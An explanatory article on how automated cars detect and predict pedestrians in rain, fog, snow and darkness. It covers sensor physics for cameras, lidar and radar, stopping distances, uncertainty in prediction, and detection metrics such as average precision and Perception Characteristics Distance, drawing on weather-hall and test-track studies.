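# Automated cars, bad weather and pedestrians: how poor visibility and unclear intentions make driving decisions uncertain

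## How does an automated car decide what to do about a pedestrian?

In an automated car, a computer steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, using data from the car's sensors. Some of these cars already carry paying passengers through cities with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has passed 200 million miles without a human driver.

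In cities, automated cars drive close to pedestrians, who are hard to plan around because they can stop, turn or step off a kerb in less than a second, often without any clear sign beforehand. Rain, fog, snow and darkness also degrade the sensor data, so the car may fail to detect a pedestrian.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street, and a person is standing at the kerb some way ahead, facing the road. The car can carry on, slow down or brake to a stop. If the person is waiting for a bus, it should carry on, but doing so could kill someone who is about to cross. Braking hard for everyone standing near the road would make the car useless and would annoy or endanger drivers behind it.

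### From the sensors to the brakes

In the traditional design, an automated car works in stages, and each stage passes its results to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes these stages as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

An automated car usually senses its surroundings with cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record colour and fine detail, which lets the software tell a person from a post and read a traffic light. Lidar measures the three-dimensional shape of the scene by timing reflected laser pulses. Radar measures distance and speed using reflected radio waves, and it works in much of the rain and fog that obscures a camera's view.

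Detection turns this raw data into a list of objects. The entry for the person at the kerb might be "pedestrian, 45 metres ahead, one metre to the right of the lane". The car cannot tell from a single snapshot whether someone is standing still or walking, so tracking links detections over time to work out the person's speed and heading. A stored map can also show where the kerb runs and whether there is a marked crossing.

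The car's prediction system estimates where a tracked pedestrian could be over the next several seconds. It usually gives several possibilities, such as a 70% chance that the person stays put, a 20% chance that they cross and a 10% chance that they walk off along the pavement. The planning system weighs these possibilities to choose a path and speed for the car, and the control system converts that plan into steering angle and brake pressure.

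Engineers like this arrangement because they can test, repair or replace one stage without touching the others. But problems arise in how the stages work together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a detection stage may be optimized for a score that has little to do with good driving, and that a prediction stage may produce futures the planner cannot use. Information is also lost between stages. If detection passes on only a box with a position and a speed, the planner gets no information that the person had just glanced over their shoulder at the traffic. Worse, if detection misses a person entirely, no later stage can take that person into account.

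### One network in place of the chain

The main alternative is "end-to-end" learning, in which engineers train the whole process, from sensor data to driving, as one system. If the system produces a bad output during training, such as a path that passes too close to a person, training adjusts every layer of the network, including those that process the raw images. The network can then learn which details of a pedestrian matter without engineers specifying them. Tesla adopted this approach in 2024. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network that works from camera images.

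The contrast is often overstated. Guan and colleagues note that many end-to-end systems still form recognisable intermediate pictures of the scene, such as an overhead map or a set of objects. According to Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system and doesn't specify how many parts it has.

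Waymo's design combines the two ideas. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three learned parts. A fast encoder merges camera, lidar and radar data into objects. A slower vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. A decoder uses both results to predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car. Training corrections pass through all three parts, but the system still keeps an explicit list of objects. A separate validation layer uses structured information like this to check each proposed path before the car follows it.

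Waymo maintains that a pure end-to-end system cannot meet its safety standard. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) contrasts that claim with the approaches of Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, and notes that the standards Waymo promotes also favour a company with its head start. The dispute is unresolved, but both designs are limited by what their sensors can detect. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much." If no sensor detects a pedestrian, a validation layer has no basis for rejecting a path that would hit them.

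### Who is watching the road, and in what conditions

Products called "self-driving" differ widely in how they divide the driving between the person and the car. The usual reference, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is a standard from SAE International, an association of engineers. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full).

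Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the system helps with steering, speed or both while a human driver supervises and must step in when something goes wrong. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rule for Level 2 systems, states that they "assist the driver but never replace the driver". From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task, and the standard calls it an automated driving system. A Level 3 system may still ask a person in the car to take over. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop without help in the conditions its makers designed it for, and Level 5 removes the restriction on conditions.

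A system's level depends on the role its designers assign to the human, not on how well it drives. Nebot and Berrio Perez discuss a growing class of products, marketed as "supervised" self-driving or "L2++", that can handle nearly an entire city trip. These are still driver assistance because a person must watch throughout. If such a car fails to detect someone at the kerb, the driver is supposed to notice, whereas a driverless car has nobody to do so.

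SAE International excludes automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars have, from the six levels because it steps in only for a moment and does not drive on a sustained basis. It still matters here because it has to detect pedestrians in rain and darkness, as automated cars do.

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers design it for. These can include road type, area, speed, time of day and weather. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A robotaxi's domain is far wider but may still exclude snow.

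A system that cannot cope with fog is not supposed to drive in fog, but the weather can change during a trip. SAE International leaves the automated driving system to determine when a change, such as a sudden downpour, is serious enough to require a fallback. The system therefore has to assess the conditions using sensors that the downpour is degrading.

Regulators have built the same idea into law. The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lists fog and rain among the disturbances, other than broken parts, that a safe system must handle. It gives a lower top speed as one possible response. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules require these systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global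 rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft of the UN's technical regulation required manufacturers to specify the weather and lighting in their operational design domain, as the law firm Sidley explained in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The person at the kerb can be hard to predict even in perfect light. If they lean forward, look left, hesitate and shift their weight back, software trained on millions of similar scenes may still estimate an even chance that they will cross, because people who behave like this sometimes cross and sometimes don't. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from the situation itself or from noise in the measurements, and more training does not remove it.

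In a different scene, it is snowing, and the person stands under a large umbrella that hides their head and shoulders. The training data contained no shape like this. The doubt about what the object is comes from a gap in what the model has learned, so it is called epistemic uncertainty. More examples of people under umbrellas in snow would reduce it. Lebede and Nadarajah (2025), in *Enhancing autonomous systems with bayesian neural networks*, likewise distinguish a lack of knowledge from the noise inherent in the data.

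More training will not settle whether the hesitating person crosses, but watching for another half-second might, because by then the person may have stepped out or turned away. Watching the umbrella for longer helps only if it reveals something the model can recognise, such as a pair of walking legs. The lasting fix is new training data, but that comes too late for the car already on the street. Worse, an ordinary neural network may label the umbrella a road sign with high confidence, because it gives a single answer with no separate measure of the uncertainty caused by gaps in its training.

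Any doubt also has to reach the part of the system that chooses the car's path. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SUPER-AD* that current end-to-end planners treat the perceived scene as fully reliable. Their camera-only system divides a map of the car's surroundings into small cells. For each cell, a network estimates the probability p that the surface is drivable, and the system uses p to compute an ambiguity H, which runs from 0 (no doubt) to 1 (even odds). The cell's safety score is p(1 − H) + 0.5H. A cell with p = 0.9 has an H of about 0.47, so its score falls from 0.9 to about 0.71, closer to a neutral 0.5. The planner then rates each candidate path by its lowest-scoring cell.

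The method achieved leading results on NAVSIM, a benchmark of real driving scenes, but the traffic in that benchmark does not react to the car. The score concerns where the car may drive, and the car also needs a separate estimate of whether a person will walk into that space a second later.

### How much road the car needs

All this thinking has a deadline, which follows from the distance the car needs to stop. Call the car's speed v. Between the moment the person becomes detectable as a hazard and the moment the brakes bite, a delay τ passes while the sensors, the computer and the brake system do their work. The car still moves at full speed, so it covers a distance vτ. After that it slows at a steady rate a. It takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, and so covers another v²/(2a). The total is

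d = vτ + v²/(2a)

At 50 km/h, v is 13.9 metres per second. This example assumes a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 m/s² on a dry road and 4.5 m/s² on a wet one. These values are illustrative; the real ones vary with the tyres, the surface and the depth of water. For comparison, under UNECE's rule for driver assistance, a collision counts as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent it. That figure is a legal threshold, not a measure of road grip.

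| Deceleration | Distance during the delay | Distance while braking | Total | Travel time to the person at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² (dry, illustrative) | 6.9 m | 13.8 m | 20.7 m | 1.5 s |
| 5 m/s² (UN threshold) | 6.9 m | 19.3 m | 26.2 m | 1.9 s |
| 4.5 m/s² (wet, illustrative) | 6.9 m | 21.4 m | 28.4 m | 2.0 s |

The last column shows how long before reaching the pedestrian the car must decide what to do. In rain, it must decide about half a second earlier, even if its sensors work perfectly. A car that reacts 20.7 metres from the pedestrian can just stop in time on a dry road, but on a wet road it is still travelling at about 30 km/h when it reaches them. Each extra tenth of a second of computing time adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance.

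A car that reacts only when a person steps off the kerb will hit them if they set off at the wrong moment, unless it can swerve. If the car's path begins 1.5 metres from the kerb and the person walks at 1.5 metres per second, they are in front of the car one second after their first step. In that second the car covers 13.9 metres, and it needs much more than that to stop, even on a dry road.

That is why prediction has to come before emergency braking. The EU's 2022 regulation made a related distinction between operational functions, such as braking for an emerging hazard, which work over milliseconds, and tactical functions, which work over seconds. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) reworded both definitions and now lists choosing the proper speed among the tactical functions. Slowing early greatly shortens the stopping distance because braking distance grows with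 the square of speed. At 30 km/h, with the same delay, the car needs only 9.1 metres to stop in the dry and 11.9 in the wet.

To make that choice in time on a wet street at 50 km/h, the car must judge, while still more than 28 metres away, whether someone is there and whether they will step out.

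## What do rain, fog, snow and darkness do to cameras, lidar and radar?

Fog removes most of a lidar's signal but almost none of a radar's. Darkness barely affects either, because both send out their own signal, but it leaves a camera short of light. Rain weakens signals only moderately in the air, and often does more harm when it settles on a lens or soaks someone's coat.

### Cameras

Fog droplets scatter away some of the light travelling from a pedestrian to the camera. They also scatter daylight into the camera, which makes the image paler. *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving scenes with fog of different densities, calculates the brightness of each pixel as Jt + A(1 − t), where J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. That share is exp(−βd), where d is the distance and β, the extinction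 coefficient, measures how much light the air removes per metre.

The veil adds the same amount of light to a pedestrian and to a wall just behind them, so it doesn't change the difference between the two. That difference shrinks by the factor t, which gives the contrast law

C = C0·exp(−βd)

where C0 is the contrast in clear air. Visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. When visibility is 50 metres, β is about 0.06 per metre, and a camera keeps about 9% of the contrast of a person 40 metres away.

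Suppose a dark coat has a brightness of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255, the wall behind it 100 and the fog 200. At 40 metres, the camera records the coat at 184 and the wall at 191, so the difference between them shrinks from 80 to 7. Software can increase that difference again, but it also amplifies the noise in the image.

In the dark, that noise is much larger compared with the signal. A camera pixel counts photons, which arrive at random, and the typical fluctuation is the square root of the count. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has about 1% noise, and one that collects 100 has about 10%. The 7 steps in the foggy image are a difference of just under 4%, which a single pixel would detect with 10,000 photons but not with 100. Averaging over neighbouring pixels reduces the noise but loses fine detail.

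A camera can also gather more light by keeping its shutter open longer, but then movement blurs the image. A car at 50 km/h travels 46 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second. Objects straight ahead barely shift in the picture during that time, but objects at the roadside, including pedestrians waiting to cross, shift sideways and blur, especially at close range.

The contrast law assumes daylight. At night, much of the light comes from the car's own headlights, so it crosses the fog twice and also lights up the droplets just in front of the car.

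Too much light also causes problems for cameras. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) reports that strong light can leave almost nothing visible to a camera, and that reflections from glossy surfaces make it hard to choose an exposure. Cameras with a high dynamic range, which record very bright and very dark areas together, largely solve the problem of sudden changes in light, such as at the end of a tunnel, but direct sun remains difficult. *AevaScenes* (2026), a collection of recordings from the San Francisco Bay Area, includes a scene where the camera image has severe sun glare but the lidar still measured distances accurately.

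Water and dirt on the lens can also ruin the image, even when the air is clear and a roadside weather station reports excellent visibility. Zhang and colleagues note that one drop can disable a camera of any resolution, and that snow can melt on the lens and then freeze into an opaque layer. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists such problems for all three sensors: condensation and raindrops on cameras, mud and ice on lidar windows, and deposits on radar covers that weaken the signal.

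### Lidar

A lidar's light crosses the fog twice, on the way to the pedestrian and on the way back. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (Kilic, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) therefore multiplies the returning signal by exp(−2αR), where R is the distance and α is the extinction coefficient at the laser's wavelength. If α equals the camera's β, the fog in the example leaves less than 1% of the signal from a person at 40 metres.

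| Distance, at 50 m visibility | Contrast left for a camera | Signal left for a lidar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% |
| 20 m | 30% | 9% |
| 28 m | 19% | 3.5% |
| 40 m | 9% | 0.8% |

The 28-metre row corresponds roughly to the stopping distance at 50 km/h on a wet road. Lidar performance falls faster with distance than camera performance, and the lidar echo also weakens as it spreads out, even in clear air. The two columns can't be used to judge which sensor is better, because a lidar can register very faint echoes, while a camera needs a certain contrast to separate a person from the background.

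Rain is much less opaque than fog. Engineers measure signal loss in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a tenfold drop. Kilic and colleagues calculate the loss in rain as 1.45 × R^0.64 dB per kilometre, where R is the rain rate in millimetres per hour. By this formula, heavy rain (16 mm/h) causes a loss of about 9 dB per kilometre and torrential rain (98 mm/h) about 27. Fog with 50-metre visibility causes a loss of about 260 dB per kilometre. Over the round trip to a person 40 metres away, the heavy rain removes about 15% of the signal and the torrential rain about 40%.

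### Echoes from the weather itself

Fog and rain scatter some of the lidar's light straight back to it. The echo from droplets close to the car hardly spreads out or weakens before it arrives. In the 50-metre fog, a patch of droplets 5 metres away therefore needs to reflect only about one four-thousandth as much light as a person 40 metres away to produce an equally strong echo. Many lidars report only the strongest echo in each direction, so, as Kilic and colleagues explain, they can record a false point near the car and no point on the real object.

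In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a vehicle's echo is among the strongest that a lidar receives in fog. They placed vehicles 10 to 20 metres from a lidar in a car park, released artificial fog in between, and recorded the full returning signal before the lidar reduced it to points. For laser directions that should have hit a vehicle, the vehicle's echo was among the three strongest in 87.1% of cases in light fog, but only 34.9% in the densest fog. In the densest fog, it was the single strongest echo in 11.6% of cases.

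They counted fog as "hard" once the average vehicle echo fell below 40% of its clear-air strength, a mild loss compared with the 99% in the example above. So a lidar can lose most of an object well before the echo becomes too faint to measure. Some of the discarded information might be recoverable from the full signal, but Ikeda and colleagues have not yet published results from a method that recovers it. Their targets were also vehicles, which are larger than pedestrians.

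Spray and snow also produce false echoes. *Coherent lidar for ride-hailing autonomous vehicles* (2025) shows a scan from a prototype Waymo lidar on a wet road, with a dense plume of spray behind every vehicle. Snow adds scattered points around the car. Zhang and colleagues also describe tests in Finland and Sweden in which snow whirled up by traffic left empty patches in the scan ahead and behind. A planner that mistakes spray for a solid object may brake unnecessarily, but a filter that removes too much spray may also remove a person standing in it.

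### Dark and wet clothing

The strength of an echo also depends on how much light the target reflects. Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020), in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, put a dummy, a car, traffic signs and three calibrated boards in a fog chamber and let the fog slowly clear. The dummy's upper half had an average reflectivity reading of 17.7, on a scale that runs to 100 for ordinary surfaces, and its darker lower half had 2.67. When the dummy was 15 metres away, its lower half almost disappeared from the scan at 40 metres of visibility but was back at 80 metres. When the dummy was 20 metres away, its lower half was still missing at 80 metres of visibility. The traffic signs, which reflect light straight back to its source, showed up fully from 15 metres away even when visibility was only 15 metres.

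Li and colleagues used these data to train a model that predicts how clear the air must be for the lidar to measure a surface correctly. For the darkest surfaces, it predicts that the lidar needs about 80 metres of visibility when the target is 10 metres away and 135 metres when it is 25 metres away. The second figure is rough, since the model's average error for dark surfaces was more than 20 metres at the longer distances.

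Rain darkens clothing, which can make pedestrians harder for lidar to detect. A thin film of water weakens the diffuse reflection that lidar relies on, so a soaked black coat returns less light than a dry one would, even if the air between the pedestrian and the car is fairly clear.

Water drops on the lidar's window also weaken its signal. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which drops cut the signal by between a quarter and a half, with small drops having the largest effect. In another test they describe, an even layer of dust on the window reduced a scanner's maximum range by 75%.

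### Would a different laser help?

Most automotive lidars use infrared light with a wavelength of 905 nanometres (nm). Others use 1550 nm, and researchers disagree about whether that helps in fog. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, a recent review, describes 1550 nm as less sensitive to fog and says that 905 nm systems lose range drastically. But the earlier fog-chamber study *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) cites a result that, when visibility is below 500 metres, the loss doesn't depend on wavelength between 600 and 1500 nm, a range that ends just below 1550 nm.

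Kutila, Pyykönen and colleagues (2018), in *Automotive LiDAR performance verification in fog and rain*, built a simple 1550 nm lidar to match a commercial 905 nm one in pulse length and beam size, then pointed both at the same target in a fog chamber. To remove the effect of laser power, they compared each lidar's echo with its own echo at 50 metres of visibility. As the fog thickened, the two signals faded at a similar rate. The lidars still differed in other ways, but the result makes physical sense because many fog droplets are considerably larger than either wavelength, and droplets of that size scatter both about equally.

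The advantage of 1550 nm lidar is that eye-safety rules allow a much stronger beam, about 20 times stronger than at 905 nm by Kutila and colleagues' estimate. Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions*, also attribute the apparently better performance of 1550 nm lidars in heavy fog to their higher power. The difference in power resolves much of the conflict, because a 1550 nm lidar can outperform a 905 nm one in fog even if the fog removes the same fraction of both beams.

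In fog, a large increase in a lidar's power extends its range only modestly. With 50 metres of visibility, the two-way law implies that a lidar with a range of 30 metres would reach about 47 metres with 20 times the power. With 20 metres of visibility, the same increase would extend a range of 15 metres to about 22. The fog's echoes also become 20 times stronger, so more power helps detect objects whose echoes are lost in detector noise, but not objects hidden by a brighter echo from the fog.

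Water also absorbs more light at 1550 nm than at 905 nm. TechWorks' *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* raises this as a possible disadvantage in heavy snow, rain and fog. A much longer wavelength may do better. *Metrology-grade mid-infrared spectroscopy for multi-dimensional perception* (2026) compared 1550 nm with 3560 nm in artificial mist at equal power and reported better penetration at 3560 nm, but it used a laboratory testbed, not a car sensor.

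Another option is coherent lidar, which compares the returning light with a copy of the light it sent out. This helps it ignore sunlight and other cars' lasers. *AevaScenes*, which used Aeva's coherent lidars, also describes them as more robust to fog. They still cannot detect light that does not return to the sensor. *Coherent lidar for ride-hailing autonomous vehicles* says that the standard version, which sweeps the laser's frequency twice, cannot handle several echoes from one direction, which are caused mainly by weather. Using three or more sweeps is one way around this.

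### Radar

Automotive radar at 77 GHz has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. *FogDrive* gives fog droplet sizes of 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, so even the largest is about a hundredth of the wavelength. Droplets this small weaken the signal so little that *FogDrive* adds no fog effect to its radar data.

Raindrops are often a millimetre or more across, close enough to radar's wavelength to weaken the signal. Zhang and colleagues put the loss at 77 GHz at about 10 dB per kilometre in rain of 25 mm/h. Kilic and colleagues' formula gives about 11 dB per kilometre for lidar in the same rain, so radar's advantage in the air comes mainly from fog. However, Zhang and colleagues give a higher figure for lidar, about 35 dB per kilometre at comparably poor visibility. At 10 dB per kilometre, radar loses about 17% of its signal over the 80-metre round trip to a pedestrian 40 metres away,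 which rarely determines whether it detects them.

Heavy rain also reflects radar signals, and these echoes matter most for targets that reflect weakly, such as pedestrians. In the simulations that Zhang and colleagues review, however, the effect was modest even at 100 mm/h of rain.

Radar has a bigger weakness in any weather, which is its coarse resolution. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. An antenna 10 centimetres wide gives a beam about 1.6 metres wide at 40 metres. At that distance, the lidar that Ikeda and colleagues used took a measurement every 7 centimetres. A radar may therefore merge a person with the parked car or lamp post beside them. *Pedestrian Detection Techniques for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* names coarse resolution as radar's main drawback because it makes individuals in a crowd hard to tell apart.

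Radar can partly compensate by measuring speed. Someone walking towards the car stands out from a parked vehicle because their echo has a different frequency. But radar only measures speed towards or away from itself, and a person walking straight across the road is moving mostly sideways, although their swinging arms and legs still give a signal. A person waiting at the kerb is as still as a lamp post, so radar may detect very little that distinguishes the two, and this is the case in which the car most needs an early warning.

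Newer "4D" radars also measure height. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) finds that fog and smoke affect lidar most and recommends using 4D radar to fill the gaps. This radar still has to work alongside the other sensors because it is better at detecting objects than identifying them. Possenti and colleagues note that radar also produces false objects when its signal bounces off several surfaces.

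### Thermal and gated cameras

Two less common sensors avoid some of these problems. A thermal camera records the heat that people and objects give off, so it needs no light. A gated camera sends out a flash of infrared light and opens its shutter only when light reflected from a chosen distance is due back. The shutter is still closed when light reflected by nearer fog arrives.

Zhang and colleagues rate the effect of weather on each sensor from 0 (negligible) to 5 (severe). In fog with visibility under 500 metres, ordinary cameras and lidar both score 4, and thermal and gated cameras score 1. With visibility under 100 metres, the thermal camera's score rises to 3 and the gated camera's to 2. Both of these cameras score 3 in heavy rain. The ratings summarise a varied literature, so they are a rough guide rather than a measurement.

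### Tests with a pedestrian dummy

Few experiments measure how these effects combine to affect pedestrian detection. Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, parked a test car with a 77 GHz radar and a 905 nm lidar in an indoor weather hall in Germany. They placed an adult dummy, turned as if crossing the road, at eight distances from 3 to 44 metres. The hall produced rain of 16 and 98 mm/h and fog with visibility of 20 and 6 metres. They recorded five seconds of data at each position and counted the dummy as detected if it produced, on average, at least ten lidar points or one radar point.

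Fog had little effect on the radar but a much greater effect on the lidar. In rain, the lidar's range stayed close to what a standard attenuation formula predicts. In the heaviest rain, the radar recorded more points than expected within 15 metres, which suggests that the rain was affecting its count.

Weihmayr and colleagues then multiplied the formula's loss terms by coefficients fitted to the measurements. For lidar, the coefficient was close to 1 in rain but 0.199 in fog, which cut the modelled loss, in decibels, to about a fifth. The coefficients were meant to capture secondary effects, such as droplets on the sensor or changes in how well the dummy reflected light. But those effects usually make detection harder, while a coefficient below 1 lowers the modelled loss, so the original formula must have overstated the loss.

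One possible reason is that droplets deflect much of the light only slightly, so some of it still reaches the target. A simpler possible reason is an error in the published equation. If γ is the attenuation in dB per kilometre and Γ is the distance in metres, the share of power left after a round trip is 10 to the power −γΓ/5000. The published equation has −γΓ/1000, which makes the exponent five times too large. A coefficient of 0.199 almost exactly cancels that error. The lidar therefore seems to have lost about as much power as the ordinary two-way law predicts, so the result is poor evidence that fog weakens lidar signals less than theory suggests.

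With the published settings, the fitted model gives a maximum range for a lidar echo from the dummy of about 22 metres in the 20-metre fog and about 9 metres in the 6-metre fog. Without the coefficient, the maximum ranges are about 7 and 3 metres.

Older tests found shorter ranges. Kutila and colleagues measured how well two lidars and a 24 GHz radar detected a pedestrian target 12 metres away.

| Condition | Velodyne lidar | Ibeo lidar | 24 GHz radar |
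|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 70% of points | 90–100% of points | not visible |
| Rain, 33 mm/h | 70% of points | 90–100% of points | not visible |
| Rain, 55 mm/h | 70% of points | 70% of points | not visible |
| Fog, 40 m visibility | on and off | on and off | not visible |
| Fog, 15 m visibility | not visible | not visible | not visible |

In both experiments, dense fog harmed lidar much more than heavy rain did. The radar results differed sharply. Kutila and colleagues' short-range radar missed the pedestrian even in clear air, while the 77 GHz radar in the later test detected the dummy, so a finding about one radar may not hold for another.

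### From the weather hall to the road

The indoor tests were easier than driving in several ways. Weihmayr and colleagues knew where the dummy was and counted the points around it, while a car on the road would have to work out that the points came from a person. To correct the lidar data for false echoes, they also recorded the same weather without the dummy, which a car on the road cannot do. The parked car met no spray. The dummy's legs did not move, however, so the radar had no change in frequency to pick out. The tests did not include a camera.

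Artificial weather has its own faults. Even inside the hall, an irregular patch of rain at 15 metres distorted the results, so Weihmayr and colleagues left that point out of their fit. In other halls, lidars have registered sprinkler water as solid vertical columns. Outdoor sprinklers cover less ground as the rain gets heavier. The rain in *REHEARSE-3D*, a data set from an outdoor track, covers up to 112 metres at 10 mm/h but 56 metres at 25 mm/h.

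Tests on an actual road gave similar results to the indoor ones. *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle’s LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* used rain of 10 to 40 mm/h and fog with visibility of 150 down to 50 metres, and found that lidar detection worsened as the weather became more severe and as distance increased.

The most thorough outdoor study comes from Britain's National Physical Laboratory and its weather service, the Met Office. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, pointed several radars, lidars and cameras at fixed targets up to 250 metres away and left them running from January 2022 to March 2024. Visibility was below a kilometre for 206 of those hours. Weather instruments recorded how conditions varied across the site, and two other systems measured signal loss in the air separately from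 the effects of wet windows and targets.

Smith and colleagues found that sensor performance fell as rain or fog increased in several of the cases they analysed. But wet sensor windows and wet targets obscured this relationship so much that they found it problematic to name a severity at which a sensor becomes unreliable. That makes it harder to write an operational design domain, which may need such a limit. Sensors on two cars in the same measured rain can perform very differently if only one car has a clean, dry lens.

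## How far away can a car reliably detect a pedestrian in bad conditions?

At 50 km/h on a wet street, a car has to detect a person at the kerb from more than 28 metres away. Whether it can depends on the software as well as the sensors, because the software has to recognise an echo or a patch of pixels as a person. The range on a sensor's data sheet is therefore a poor guide. In roadside tests by the US energy laboratory NREL, lidar detected objects over a shorter range than specified.

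### Why average precision doesn't give a distance

Researchers usually grade detection software by its average precision. The software draws a box around each object it detects and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box closely enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common threshold is 0.5.

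The grading program goes through the boxes from highest to lowest confidence, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and a perfect score is 100%.

Average precision doesn't account for distance. Suppose a test has 100 images of a pedestrian, one taken at each metre from 1 to 100. One detector finds the person in every image up to 40 metres and in none beyond. Another finds the person in 40 images scattered across the whole range. If neither raises a false alarm, both have an average precision of 40%, but only the first gives the planner a reliable detection distance.

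Average precision also treats each image separately, so it doesn't show whether a detector repeatedly loses and regains the same object. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a detector tracking the car in front on a motorway. The detector's confidence stayed at 0.90 or more at close range but dropped as low as 0.24 at long range, although the car never left the picture. Driving software that ignores detections below 0.4 would repeatedly lose the car and find it again.

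### A score in metres

The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is the farthest distance at which a detection is good enough, often enough. For each image, Jiang and colleagues multiply the overlap by the confidence to get a score y. A box with an overlap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.7 scores 0.56. The user chooses a quality threshold y\* and a probability threshold p\*, and the PCD is

PCD = the largest distance x at which P(y > y\*) > p\*

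To estimate that probability, the method fits a smooth curve to the scores, which gives the average score μ at each distance. A statistical test then finds the distances at which the scatter around the curve changes. Between these distances, the method models the scores as normally distributed around the curve with a constant standard deviation σ.

Under that assumption, the condition becomes μ − zσ > y\*, where z depends on p\* and is 1.28 when p\* is 0.9. Suppose the average score at 30 metres is 0.6 and y\* is 0.5. If σ is 0.05, the left side is 0.54 and the detector passes. If σ is 0.1, the left side is 0.47 and the detector fails, although its average score is the same.

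The choice of p\* determines how scatter affects the distance. At 0.5, z is zero and scatter has no effect. Below 0.5, z is negative, so a more erratic detector gets a *longer* distance. Jiang and colleagues suggest setting both thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3 for emergency braking, where missing a person is worse than a false alarm. A low y\* makes sense there because a faint detection is better than none, but a low p\* is harder to justify, since a detector could pass at 0.3 while falling short of y\* in almost 70% of images.

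The definition also uses the farthest distance at which the detector passes, even if it fails at a nearer one. The distance up to which it never fails would be more useful to a planner.

### Results for a pedestrian dummy

Jiang and colleagues drove a car towards a red saloon and a pedestrian dummy on the Virginia Smart Roads, a test track with towers that produce artificial rain. They ran five detection models on the camera images and averaged each model's PCD over many combinations of the two thresholds. The table gives these averages for the dummy, in metres.

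| Model | Clear daylight | Rainy daylight | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Grounding DINO | 22.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 10.2 |
| DyHead | 22.4 | 20.8 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| YOLOX | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| GLIP | 27.4 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 13.6 |
| Mean of the five | 22.2 | 18.9 | 11.8 | 7.3 |

Darkness reduced detection performance more than rain did. Four of the five models did worse in daylight rain than in clear daylight, and all five did worse on the rainy night. GLIP unexpectedly improved in daylight rain. This may reflect the images more than the weather, because the rainy set extended to 240 metres instead of 214 and had fewer images.

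Streetlights made all five models worse at detecting the dummy but made four of the five better at detecting the car. Jiang and colleagues also tested five segmentation models, which trace an object's outline instead of drawing a box around it. On the rainy night, all five scored zero for the dummy, but with streetlights they scored between 0.6 and 5.0 metres. These results conflict and come from one dummy and a few hundred images per condition, so they don't show whether street lighting helps.

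Each of these figures averages the results of strict standards, which give short distances, and lenient ones, which give longer distances, so none is a distance at which a car can count on detecting someone. The averaging also hides most of the scatter in the scores. If the scores fall steadily with distance and the thresholds run evenly from 0 to 1, the average PCD equals the area under the curve of average scores, whatever the scatter. The published numbers fit this. GLIP's mean score for the dummy in clear daylight was 0.132 over a range of 214 metres. Multiplying the two gives about 28 metres, close to the 27.4 in the table. For a real braking decision, the PCD at a single pair of thresholds chosen for that purpose would be more useful.

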